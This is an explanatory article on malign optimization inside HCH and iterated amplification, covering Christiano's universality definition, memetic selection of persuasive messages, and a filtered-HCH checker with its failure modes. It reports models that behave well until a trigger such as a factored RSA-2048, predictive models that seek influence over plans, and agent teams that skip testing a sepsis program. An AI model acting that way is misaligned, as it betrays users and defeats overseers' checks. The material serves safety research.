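# Malign optimization inside HCH and Christiano's universality response

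## HCH, iterated amplification and the idea of universality

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized question-answering system: a human answers a question with help from copies of the same system, which answer subquestions in the same way. In a 2019 post, *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether harmful, goal-directed reasoning could arise inside HCH although every human in it means well, and whether HCH could detect such reasoning itself. (A consequentialist process, in his usage, is one that selects its outputs for their effects. The ethical theory of the same name plays no part.)

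Nobody has built HCH, and nobody could build it at full size. It matters because it is the ideal for iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. If HCH is dangerous, iterated amplification is dangerous even when the training goes perfectly.

### The tree and its budget

Christiano introduced HCH in 2016 with a thought experiment about a man called Hugh. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he could use the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree of people who pass questions down and answers up.

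Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketched how a human might break up one realistic question, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. With made-up answers, the top of the tree looks like this:

- Which design is better, A or B?
  - Which would be more useful? *A, because it reaches more neighbourhoods.*
  - Which costs less in total? *B, by about a tenth.*
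  - What could go wrong with either? *B's tunnel runs through wet ground and may open late.*

Hugh reads the three answers and replies "A". To choose A, he had to decide that wider reach and a lower risk of delay justify the extra money, a value judgment that none of the three answers contains. The copies below him can split their own questions too. The copy working on cost might ask separately about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the copy working on construction might ask what comparable projects have cost. If everyone asks three subquestions and the tree runs ten levels below Hugh, it contains 88,573 people, and hardly any of them know the original question.

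The tree also needs a way to stop. If Hugh forwarded every question unchanged and repeated whatever came back, the chain would never end, nobody would work on the question, and any answer would fit the definition. A budget, N, prevents this by limiting how much computation the tree may use on a question. Hugh uses some of it for his own thinking and divides the rest among his subquestions, so each copy has a smaller budget than the person who asked, and the copies at the bottom answer without help.

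### From the tree to a trained model

Iterated amplification replaces the copies with a machine-learning model, X. A human, H, receives a question, asks X subquestions one at a time, and then writes a final answer. X is then trained to predict H's answer, and the process repeats with the improved X. At first X's answers are noise, so H in effect works alone. Once X has learned to copy H's simple answers, H can handle slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and X learns to answer those too. Each round adds roughly one more level to the tree that X imitates. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, identifies HCH as the end point of this process if the training data, model size and training time are all infinite.

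Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one of them, the model X had to work out where an item ends up after as many as 64 applications of the same shuffle, and the question was split into two successive questions that each covered half the applications. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training. These results are decent evidence that the loop is stable, but they are no evidence about HCH, because a hand-written algorithm played the human throughout and such an algorithm can't be persuaded of anything.

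One of the two places where the method can fail is the step from HCH to the model. Training compares answers, and Christiano and colleagues expected that the trained model's internal procedure would generally not resemble the tree, so a model might match HCH on every training question and behave differently later. A year after Christiano's 2019 posts appeared, Rohin Shah devoted an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* to them. He repeats a deliberately silly example of a model that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes.

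Malign optimization could also arise in HCH itself, in which case a model could imitate the tree perfectly and inherit the problem. Hubinger treats this as a separate problem, which he calls outer alignment. He hopes that a system consisting only of humans, whom its designers can choose and instruct, will draw all its optimization power from those humans and none from memetic selection (the process by which messages that people pass on more readily become more common, true or not). A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about imitation learners with provable safety bounds, was less hopeful. The commenter granted that the method might one day support a faithful simulation of HCH, but added that "HCH is probably not aligned".

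Christiano's question concerns this second kind of failure. The danger is a malign computation that many humans in the tree carry out together. It pursues a goal that none of them has and that the tree's users would reject.

### Ascription universality

If such a process is under way and includes a plan to mislead the users, it also contains information about why the plan would work. If HCH could access all the information in any process of that size, it could recognize that the plan was deceptive. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define the property HCH would need to do this, which he called ascription universality. He chose the awkward name partly to mark the definition as preliminary.

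The definition compares a question-answering system, A, with some other computation, C, so it needs a way to tell what each of them believes. This is easy for A, because we can ask it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then that is its belief. This procedure would misjudge someone who lied or spoke another language, but people want to use A for its answers, so the definition treats those answers as its beliefs.

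C may be any computation, including one that cannot answer questions or gives misleading answers. Christiano allows any "reasonable" procedure for ascribing beliefs to it. An outsider can watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer what it must believe about the position. Another procedure is to look at what an output depends on. For example, if a program prints 1 for some number and would have printed 0 had the number been composite, the program in some sense "knows" that the number is prime. Beliefs can also be ascribed to part of a computation. A procedure is reasonable if it does not do the hard work itself. Shah gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to every question, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Anyone who credits the program with that insight has supplied the insight themselves.

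Christiano conceded that this is the least formal step. A commenter objected that outputs alone cannot reveal the beliefs of an agent that is less than perfectly rational, so the interpreter ends up prescribing beliefs rather than finding them. Christiano's reply to a related question partly answers this objection. He requires A to do better than every reasonable interpretation of C's beliefs at once, without assuming that there is a fact about what C really believes. Adding arbitrary interpretations to the list makes this no harder, because arbitrary beliefs are easy to beat. The only beliefs that are hard to beat are the ones that C has made accurate by actual work. However, "reasonable" is still undefined, and any proof of universality would need a definition.

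Next comes the comparison. One might want A to be closer to the truth than C on every quantity, but this asks too much even of a reasoner who only ever learns true things. Someone who hears that a die shows an even number has learned something. If the die in fact shows a two, her probability for a six has just gone up from 1/6 to 1/3, and on that point she is worse off than before. Christiano therefore brings in an observer, and asks whose beliefs the observer would adopt after learning about both. Write E for the observer's expectations, E1 for A's beliefs and E2 for C's. Then E1 *epistemically dominates* E2, from this observer's standpoint, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ

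E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

X can be any quantity with finite limits. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so the expected value of X is the probability of yes. E1[X] is A's estimate of X. Φ(E1, E2) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the observer's own estimate of X once she has that information, and the right side is the estimate she then expects A to give. The right side has an outer E because she may not know A's estimate. Dominance means that the two sides are equal whatever she learns about A and C.

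"Nice" properties are simple to define and open in the topological sense, meaning that when such a property holds, finitely many of the estimates in E1 and E2, known to finite precision, are enough to establish it. Christiano thought some restriction of this sort was the minimum needed to avoid paradoxes, since X may itself be a question about what A or C believes. He was not sure he had found exactly the right condition.

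No single A can dominate everything, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems and matches each computation C to a member A[C]. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. For HCH, one target he named in the comments was that a tree with budget kN and some advice should dominate a tree with budget N and no advice, where k is a constant greater than 1. It matters that k is constant, because if the required ratio grew with N, understanding a larger tree would take a larger multiple of that tree's own budget.

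A family of question-answering systems A[·] is *ascription universal* if, for every computation C, the beliefs expressed in A[C]'s answers dominate those any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

Suppose X is 1 if transit design B has a serious hidden fault. A reasonable procedure ascribes to C an estimate of 0.9, A[C] answers 0.2, and the observer hears both numbers. If A[C] dominates C, she expects 0.2, because A[C] is supposed to have already used whatever was useful in C. Raising her estimate even to 0.3 because of C's estimate would imply that C contained useful information that A[C] had missed. If she hears only C's 0.9, dominance allows her to raise her own estimate, perhaps to 0.7, but she must then also expect A[C]'s answer to average 0.7 in such cases.

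Her trust depends on how a system arrived at its estimate, so two systems with identical outputs can deserve different amounts of trust. Shah imagines two trivial programs, one that outputs "P equals NP" and one that outputs the opposite. One of them is right, but neither gives anyone a reason to believe it. Programs like these are easy to dominate. A program that has predicted well for years is harder to dominate, even if nobody can explain its success, and such programs are the main source of doubt about whether HCH is universal.

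### Why an observer, and whether that is enough

Christiano resorted to an observer because he had no workable definition of knowledge or justified belief. The drawback is that A[C] must know everything the observer knows. The equation can therefore fail for a silly reason, such as the observer having just thought of a random number, which no tree of humans could know.

A commenter proposed weakening the condition to require only that, once the observer has A's estimate of X, further information about A and C should not change her mind about X. Christiano answered with a counterexample in which the observer has seen how a coin landed and A has not, while A knows two quantities, Z0 and Z1, that the observer does not. X is Z1 if the coin landed heads and Z0 if it landed tails. If Z0 is 0, Z1 is 1, and the coin landed heads, A estimates X at 0.5 because it has not seen the coin. But if the observer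 also learns A's estimates of Z0 and Z1, she can work out that X is 1. Because she knows something A does not, further information about A's beliefs changes her mind, which violates the weaker condition too.

A system may therefore be universal from one person's standpoint but not from another's. In Christiano's example, engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. The definition is also demanding because, as Shah points out, it requires the observer to trust A[C] over her own prior opinion. If Φ is the information that A[C] answers 0.2, the equation requires her to expect 0.2, whatever she thought before.

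Christiano still considered the subjective version good enough. Suppose that C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the observer has reason to think that the backdoor would work, then from her perspective A[C] knows about it too. C may still get lucky by relying on an assumption that A[C] regards as silly but that happens to be true, though the observer has no reason to expect this in advance. If someone searches through many computations for one that will fool A, the remedy is to count the search itself as part of C. In Christiano's view, people worry about AI because they have an argument that something bad will happen, so a technique that defuses the argument removes the reason to worry. This seems right, but it won't reassure anyone who doubts the observer's judgment, and the observer is likely to be the developer.

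Christiano did not expect HCH to be universal if its humans could receive arbitrarily complicated messages, because such messages are likely to make people behave badly. He imagined restricting each human to a small range of inputs. But people have knowledge that only comes out when they can look at a lot of material at once, so the restricted humans know less than the observer does, and HCH is no longer universal from her standpoint. One could instead judge the system from the standpoint of someone with similarly limited knowledge, and reach a conclusion such as "if you knew little chemistry, you would expect this AI to turn out well". Christiano thought that a person should be fairly happy with that conclusion, but he considered the need for such a roundabout statement a symptom of a deficient definition.

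### Idealized and practical versions

The idealized version assumes perfect optimization, and A[C] depends only on how complex C is. One candidate for A is a debate between two perfect debaters before a human judge. Another is max-HCH, a variant of the tree in which an optimizer supplies the answers that a human, with similar help, would rate highest. Shah explains that the assumption matters so much because perfect optimization finds the best argument, or the best-informed rival, without using any resources, so A only has to present the result in plain language. Even that may be hard if the rival is a simulation of individual atoms and the question is whether the people in it are happy.

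In the practical version, the optimization is limited and A[C] gets C as a hint. It might inspect a record of C's steps or, where C is the training of a neural network, share the network's weights or consult its training data. Christiano did not expect any practical system to be universal unless its idealized counterpart was, and he thought none of his practical candidates would be universal without further ideas. He preferred to study the idealized case first because a negative answer would settle the practical case too, although a positive answer would leave most of the engineering to do.

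The 2019 series, which Shah summarizes, also used universality for other purposes. One was to ensure that an overseer knows what the agent it trains knows. An agent that writes stories might plagiarize an obscure book, and an overseer that is more capable in general could still miss the plagiarism because it never found the book. A universal overseer would know about the copying because the agent does. If such an overseer rewards each action by how good it expects the action to be, and the agent picks the action with the higher reward, an observer who trusts the overseer over the agent must agree with the choice. Another purpose was to expose malicious predictive models. A system that plans using a learned model of the world might settle on a model that predicts well in order to gain influence over the plans. A universal HCH could recognize the model's aims and discard it, or could supply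 starting assumptions good enough that malicious models would predict worse than HCH does. The commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a similar defence, in which the system must itself notice any improvement on its assumptions that an attacker inside one of its hypotheses has noticed. In the settings Shah describes, Christiano hoped to give the trusted role to HCH, but a tree large enough to fill that role may also be large enough to contain malign computations.

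## A message that spreads through the tree because it persuades

Suppose a copy of Hugh far down the tree is asked what a tunnel costs in wet ground. He ignores the question and writes back that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by an argument. The copy above him finds the argument alarming and sends it up in place of the cost estimate, and the next copy does the same. If copies pass a message on because they find it compelling, it can reach Hugh whether or not it is true. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave an example of this kind in 2022, in the comments on his sceptical post about HCH.

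In a very large tree, many copies will write such messages. Where branches meet, someone receives several of them and has to choose which to pass on, so the messages that reach the top have been chosen over others many times. Wentworth thought it made little difference that everyone involved means well, because the outcome depends on which messages people forward and hardly at all on why.

Summarizing Christiano's 2019 post in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah writes that selection among messages across 10^100 humans should be much stronger than the evolution that produced us, and so could be quite dangerous. But the strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. If everyone asks ten subquestions, a tree has 10^100 people at its hundredth level, so a message that starts there goes through only about 100 rounds of selection on its way up, vastly fewer than evolution had. Each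 round can accomplish much more, however, because people who reword a message understand what they are changing, while genetic mutations are blind. The comparison is therefore a reason to worry, but we can't use it to judge how much to worry.

### How many copies reach the top

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the danger depends on. Everyone asks b subquestions and the tree has d levels below Hugh, which puts b^d people at the bottom. A share r of them write an urgent message instead of an answer. Each person who receives such a message accepts it and passes it on with probability q. To come out at the top, a message has to convince d people in a row, the last of them Hugh. The expected number of messages that manage this is

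r × b^d × q^d = r(bq)^d.

If b = 10, d = 6 and r = 1/10,000, there are a million people at the bottom of the tree, and 100 of them write an urgent message. The expected number of messages that reach the top is about 1.6 if q is 0.5, and 0.0001 if q is 0.1. Doubling the depth to twelve raises the first number to about 24,000 and leaves the second unchanged. With ten branches, a deeper tree is more dangerous if people forward more than one in ten of the urgent messages they receive, and safer if they forward fewer.

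The same arithmetic shows how strongly the tree selects for persuasive wording. If people forward a dull version of a message 10% of the time and a gripping version 50% of the time, the gripping version gains a factor of 5^6, or 15,625, over the dull one across six levels. Even if it starts a thousand times rarer, it outnumbers the dull version at the top by about 16 to 1.

The formula leaves out competition and mutation. Hugh can't read 24,000 messages, and a copy who sends up one short answer has to drop the rest, so the true count would be far lower and the surviving messages more persuasive. Copies will also reword what they pass on, which may garble a message or improve it, and if improved versions spread, q rises as the message climbs. Deliberate checking lowers q. A copy who has learned to distrust anything that doesn't answer his question has a low q, and he can also use part of his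 budget to ask whether the argument is sound.

The formula also treats each reader's decision as independent, although every reader is a copy of Hugh. Christiano discusses this problem in *Universality and security amplification*, a post about protecting groups of copies from inputs that make a person behave badly. If one copy goes wrong by chance, say once in a million days, the other copies can outvote him. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade the other copies who see it too. For an argument that reliably works on Hugh, q is close to 1 everywhere in the tree.

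### From a mistake to a plan

A persuasive error is not by itself a malign computation. If a copy misremembers a figure and confidently reports that tunnels in wet ground always flood, Hugh may choose the wrong design, but nothing shaped the mistake to make him do so.

The wording of a message that has survived selection suits readers like Hugh, even if nobody designed it, much as the wording of an old chain letter suits the people who keep copying it. But the message can't react. If the next reader thinks of an awkward question, the message contains a reply only if an earlier reader happened to add one when copying it. A process that plans would anticipate the question and choose its words accordingly, and it would look for another route to the top if one were closed. Planning requires some record of the situation, a picture of the reader, and enough computation to compare options, all of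 which a paragraph of text lacks.

The people who read the message already have the abilities needed for planning. Suppose the message ends by asking each reader to use his own subtree to find out how to explain the danger most clearly to the person above him. A persuaded reader would do this in good faith, and his subtree would then be working out what will convince the next reader. If such requests spread because they succeed, many humans are together choosing messages for their effects, in the service of a claim that none of them has properly checked. This is speculation, but it shows that the planning need not evolve from nothing, because the readers can supply it.

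Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he did not understand Christiano's post very well and would benefit from an example of malicious optimization arising on top of HCH even when its humans see only a small set of inputs that are safe for them. Wentworth gave a concrete example two years later, but it only partly meets Shah's request because its humans can read anything.

### Copies of one person

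Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions about human institutions to a setting that lacks their main defects. People in a real organization have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help. Economists assume these differences when they explain why firms exist or why markets are inefficient, and most of the inefficiencies disappear from their models without that assumption. Real organizations also have to limit their staff, whereas HCH can add coordinators almost freely.

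Wentworth answered with the example of the urgent message, which needs no conflict of interest. Dai objected that employees gain by claiming credit for themselves, so experience with real institutions can't show how much trouble would remain without that motive. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal and were not gaming the credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people tend to withhold evidence against their own answers by reflex. Copies in HCH would do this too, and an answer without its counterevidence is more convincing and spreads further.

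The startups are weak evidence for memetic selection in particular, because twenty people can also fail to coordinate when each knows things the others don't. Dai's objection weakens the general analogy between HCH and a bureaucracy, but not the example of the urgent message, which relies only on people being persuadable. Another commenter similarly thought that this sort of selection could become a major problem for any scheme that divides work among agents, but saw no great real-world evidence that it alone makes such teams useless.

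One commenter suggested putting the humans in a science laboratory so that they could test a good share of the subquestions by experiment. The commenter suspected that HCH is especially vulnerable to memetic selection because its humans so rarely check anything against the world. In the calculation, an experiment lowers q for false messages but leaves it high for true ones, which general suspicion cannot do. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the humans could run experiments, though he expected people to avoid tests that might refute their answers. Many urgent messages would also concern questions no laboratory could answer in time, such as what the user will regret in thirty years.

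Choosing the right human might also help. Wentworth thought that a tree of copies of himself would watch for this problem. He then distrusted that thought, because most people probably believe that a bureaucracy made of their own copies would outperform real bureaucracies, and most of them are probably wrong.

### Good parts and a bad whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a more general doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky argues that if the room can understand Chinese when the man inside doesn't, the room can also lack the man's decency. The man's good intentions apply only to what he understands, so he can't even use the room to order a dish he likes.

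Yudkowsky's test case was a group of people who each work for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Together they are supposed to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He could not see how they would do this without operating a machine that none of them understood, and then none of them could tell whether the machine was using the method for good or ill.

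Christiano, whose replies appear within the text, argued that particular optimization pressures make a system go bad, and he did not defend the claim that good parts make a good whole. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimization, and repeat. Yudkowsky pointed out that a large enough group might in effect run a search for whatever wins its own members' approval, and he expected such a search to end up manipulating them. Christiano agreed that if well-meaning agents carry out a harmful search, "we're back to square one". He thought they disagreed about whether people can divide up difficult thinking without starting such a search, and he hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

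So Yudkowsky's argument rules out a guarantee against the harm but doesn't show that the harm will occur. Wentworth's example is more relevant to Christiano's plan, because a tree in which people send each other free text already selects among messages, even if no one intended it to.

### Restricting what each human reads

Christiano proposes limiting each human to a small range of inputs to keep such messages from reaching anyone. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. If every attack has at least a certain complexity, and the group can break any question into pieces simpler than that, no individual ever has to read an attack.

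To measure complexity, he imagines a well-meaning person who picks a question Q at random, using any of the strategies such a person might think of. Write µ(Q) for the probability that Q comes up. Its complexity is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so an ordinary question has low complexity and a bizarre, carefully crafted one has high complexity. Half of the time, the person first picks some other question and then takes one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. If a subquestion Q′ arises from the questions Q1, Q2 and so on, this strategy alone gives

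µ(Q′) > (µ(Q1) + µ(Q2) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than Q1 as long as Q1 accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of the questions that lead to Q′. With N = 16 the limit is 1 in 32, so someone who sees only the subquestion should have at most that chance of guessing where it came from. "What does a kilometre of tunnel cost in wet ground?" could easily meet this condition, but a plea addressed to the person choosing between designs A and B would not. Christiano was sure that this was not yet the right definition.

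He also estimated how far one could test the safe set. A person who writes a query every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. They could therefore feasibly check whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 queries, quite unsafe relying on 10^30, and did not know where in between the attacks would begin. These figures count different queries, so the tree can be any size as long as all its humans draw on the same small set.

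This would stop Wentworth's message in its original form, because no copy could read the whole argument. But restricted humans can also lose whole skills. If no translator is allowed to see an entire French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted such losses if enough restricted humans could still reason their way to arbitrarily sophisticated conclusions. He left open whether they could.

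Even then, he thought, a team of cooperative people might misbehave. The group still selects among patterns of behaviour that spread through it, and these patterns may become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", where "incorrigible" means resistant to correction. He expected that the methods for protecting individuals would probably work on groups too, but he found this confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it. Shah's missing example would have to show a harmful pattern of this kind, assembled from many short messages that are each safe to read.

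The group can also go wrong without a message spreading. Suppose a copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which action is best according to that description. Each question is harmless alone, but together they start a search for the action that best fits the description, even where the description is wrong, and nothing in that search favors letting the user correct it. Christiano thought good sense would not be enough to avoid this. The humans would need a theory of which kinds of optimization cause trouble, and none existed.

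### Teams of language models

Researchers can't run HCH, but they can compare a team of AI agents with a single agent on the same job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made sure that no program could do both. In one version, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coders who couldn't contact one another directly.

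The teams' programs usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

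Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. A single agent's average advantage over a team shrank from 24 points to about 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. On the news task, this explanation held up consistently only for Opus 4.7. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code.

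This supports Yudkowsky's premise that good parts can make a bad whole, in a setting where each agent did better alone. It is weak evidence about memetic selection, because the teams had nine members and one level of delegation, so no message had to pass through many levels, and the members were language models working on shared files, not humans. The failure was also the opposite of the one in Wentworth's example, where a copy leaves his assigned task to raise an alarm and everyone passes it on. In the sepsis teams, agents stayed within their tasks and too few raised an alarm.

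That makes it less attractive to defend HCH in the obvious way, by telling every copy to answer only the question in front of him and discard anything else that comes up from below. The safety lead worked because one agent had permission to do the opposite. A rule strict enough to stop a false alarm at the first copy who reads it would also stop a true warning that the tunnel is going to flood.

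## A tree that checks its own transcripts

Someone who sees only the message can't easily tell a false alarm about the tunnel from a true one. The transcript, which records every question, subquestion and answer in one run of HCH, would help because it shows whether a copy worked out the flood risk from the geology or six copies in a row passed on a paragraph that nobody had checked. In *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, Christiano proposed using HCH to inspect the transcript.

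### Filter and filtered-HCH

The proposal replaces HCH with two procedures that call each other. Following Shah's summary, with τ standing for a transcript, they look roughly like this:

```
filtered-HCH(Q):
    a human answers Q, sending subquestions to filtered-HCH
    τ = the transcript of this work
    if Filter(τ) says "problematic": return ⟂
    otherwise: return the answer

Filter(τ):
    do this three times:
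        argument = filtered-HCH("What is the best argument
                                 that τ is problematic?")
        verdict  = filtered-HCH("In light of this argument, should
                                 we treat τ as problematic?")
    return the majority verdict
```

The symbol ⟂ means that no answer is available. A copy who asks about tunnel costs and gets ⟂ can rephrase the question, make his own estimate, or report that the cost is unknown. Subquestions also go to filtered-HCH, so every answer has to pass a check before the asker sees it. To travel up the tree, an urgent message would therefore need to pass Filter and convince a reader at every level.

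Filter asks for an argument first because a transcript may be enormous and the problem may be in one small part of it. A good argument directs the judge to that part, for example by pointing out that the copy working on cost never mentions cost and urges his reader to forward the message. Filter needs the second question because someone can find an argument against any transcript, so asking only the first would block every transcript.

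In plain HCH, a person relies on the answers he receives much as he would rely on a sum he did himself yesterday. Filter can't do the same, because the dangerous part of a bad transcript is likely to be a passage that persuades people like Hugh. Shah notes that Filter therefore treats the transcript as untrusted input. It can split a suspicious passage into pieces and ask what a reader who believed it would do next, without any one copy reading the whole passage. In 2016 Christiano sketched how this might work even for a single sentence. Each word goes to a copy who can answer questions about it, and other copies work out the meaning from those answers. These precautions take computation, which is one reason to expect Filter to need more of it than the run it inspects.

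### The attacker's own knowledge

The checker consists of the same well-meaning people as the tree, so it needs some advantage if it is to notice an attack that they missed. Christiano's argument, as Shah reports it, is that the attack itself supplies the advantage. It has three premises:

1. A malign computation that could break HCH "knows" why its attempt would work.
2. Filtered-HCH with budget kN epistemically dominates every computation that HCH can run with budget N.
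3. If filtered-HCH knows why a computation could break HCH, Filter judges the transcript problematic.

It follows that Filter blocks the attack.

It makes sense to say that an attack "knows" something if the attack involves planning. Suppose a group of copies is in effect working out which wording will get past the next reader. Their transcript contains the comparison between wordings, and they would have chosen differently for a reader who was harder to alarm. Any reasonable procedure would conclude that the group believes this wording works on Hugh. More careful planning leaves more such evidence for the checker to find, so checking need not become hopeless as attacks get cleverer.

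A message that has merely survived selection has no plan behind it, but the transcript also contains the versions that readers dropped. From those, a checker could learn that the surviving version survived because it was gripping. This works only if the record goes back far enough to include the selection. Hubinger raised a version of this problem in a post that Shah summarizes. Training might distill a search for ways to betray the users into the weights of a neural network, which would then behave like a lookup table. Nobody would ascribe beliefs to a lookup table, so a checker that looked only at the finished network would have no treacherous belief to match. Shah concluded that the overseer has to be universal with respect to the entire training process. This applies directly to iterated amplification, where a transcript shows the answers of the model X but not the selection during training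 that shaped them.

The argument is about attacks under way, so dormant behaviour is also a problem. Shah observes that a universal overseer knows only what an agent currently knows, and an agent that will turn on its users when it sees some future event doesn't really know this yet.

The claim about budgets is harder to defend. Whether a small k is plausible depends on how much work it takes people to understand reasoning that isn't their own. Wei Dai, commenting on the post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, thought the work of reverse-engineering a computation could easily grow faster than the computation itself, so no fixed k would be enough. Another comment there suggests a weaker rule for filtered-HCH, blocking anything the checker can't understand within kN steps. The checker then only needs to recognize when it doesn't understand something. But this rule would also block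 correct answers that came from reasoning nobody could explain, and the commenter did not think Christiano was arguing for it.

A checker that knows why a message works would answer correctly if asked whether the message would persuade Hugh even if it were false. But in Filter, the checker answers the vaguer question of whether the transcript is "problematic". It might understand exactly why a message convinces people and consider those reasons good.

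Shah also worries that an invalid argument could earn the observer's trust by being convincing, since universality requires only that the observer trust the system's beliefs over the alternatives. He believed, without being sure, that Christiano hoped to deal with this by restricting what the humans read and by using the filtering scheme. But Filter's first step is itself a search for the best argument against a transcript, and that search may turn up a persuasive false accusation. The filter can't establish that its own searches are sound, so protection has to come mainly from restricting what the humans read.

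### Failures that strike at random

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls reducing chance failures *reliability amplification* and making a group harder to attack *security amplification*. In his summary, Shah considers the filter against both kinds of failure.

For chance failures, assume that a run with budget N turns malign with probability ε, whatever its input and whatever happens in other runs. A check with budget kN is about as big as k such runs, so it turns malign with probability of about p = kε. The majority verdict is wrong in the worst case if at least two of the three checks turn malign, which happens with probability

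3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If ε is 10⁻⁶ and k is 10, then p is 10⁻⁵ and the majority fails with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than three thousand times smaller than ε. If ε is 10⁻³ and k is 50, then p is 0.05 and the majority fails with probability about 0.007, seven times larger than ε. The majority's failure probability equals ε when 3k²ε is about 1. To keep it below ε, k has to stay below about 18 for a tree that fails once in a thousand runs, and below about 577 for one that fails once in a million.

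Shah gives the result as k²ε², leaving out the factor of 3 and the tiny cubic term. He says this is much smaller than ε if k²ε is much smaller than 1, which agrees with the break-even point above. He also describes k²ε² as the chance that a malign computation gets through, which is too pessimistic if failures are independent. A malign answer gets through only if the original run also turns malign, so the probability should be multiplied by ε once more. In the example with k = 50, this gives about seven in a million, so even there the filter lets through far fewer malign answers than a plain tree would produce.

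The 0.007 still matters because malign checks can also block good answers. If they block every estimate that favors design B, Hugh will choose A without having read anything false.

The vote works better here than in the reliability amplification scheme Christiano published in 2016. As Shah points out, "is there a problem?" has only two possible answers, which makes a majority vote far more effective. In the 2016 scheme, three agents each proposed an action and then voted on the proposals, so two good agents might propose different things. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't recognize one another's answers as good, no voting procedure will push the failure rate below 1%. He also worried that a malign agent much smarter than the other two could tip the vote between their proposals towards one with a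 flaw they had missed.

All of this assumes independence, and copies of Hugh run all three checks. Suppose that when a check fails, there is a chance c that the cause affects the other two as well. The majority then fails with a probability of about

cp + 3p².

In the favorable example, with ε = 10⁻⁶ and k = 10, a c of only 1% raises the majority's failure rate from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁷, which is still a tenth of ε. Once c exceeds 1/k (10% here), the majority fails more often than a single unfiltered run, because cp then exceeds ε. Using three different people or wording the question three different ways might keep c down, but using three more copies of the same man reading the same transcript probably won't.

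### Inputs that reliably cause failure

One of Christiano's early examples of a reliable failure was an agent that goes badly wrong whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the phrase appears in a transcript and a copy in each check reads it, all three checks fail. An argument that always convinces Hugh has the same effect. For such inputs p is close to 1, and so is 3p² − 2p³.

Splitting up the input helps to some extent. If nobody reads the whole sentence, an attacker can't just write the phrase. He has to make the copies who discuss the sentence likely to produce the phrase themselves, and they can make this harder by randomly varying their wording. But the solitaire example is an easy case because changing the words removes the danger, whereas an invalid argument can still mislead however it is worded.

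For this harder case, Shah's best guess is that Christiano hopes only a small part of the whole can be malign, because the malign computation runs on top of humans who mean well. On this reading, a small instance of filtered-HCH, too small for the malign computation to run on, might be able to detect that part. Shah wrote of this section of Christiano's post, "I particularly don't understand this section".

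The same hope matters for the most obvious objection to the scheme, which is that it seems circular to rely on one large tree of Hughs to notice when another goes wrong.

Induction on the budget does not show that filtered-HCH is safe. The base case is a single person answering a safe question, and the inductive step would show that filtered-HCH is safe at any budget n if it is safe at all smaller budgets. That step fails because the check on a run with budget n has a budget of kn, which is larger than n, so the inductive hypothesis does not cover it. With k = 10, a run of 1,000 needs a check of 10,000, whose own transcript needs a check of 100,000, and so on without end.

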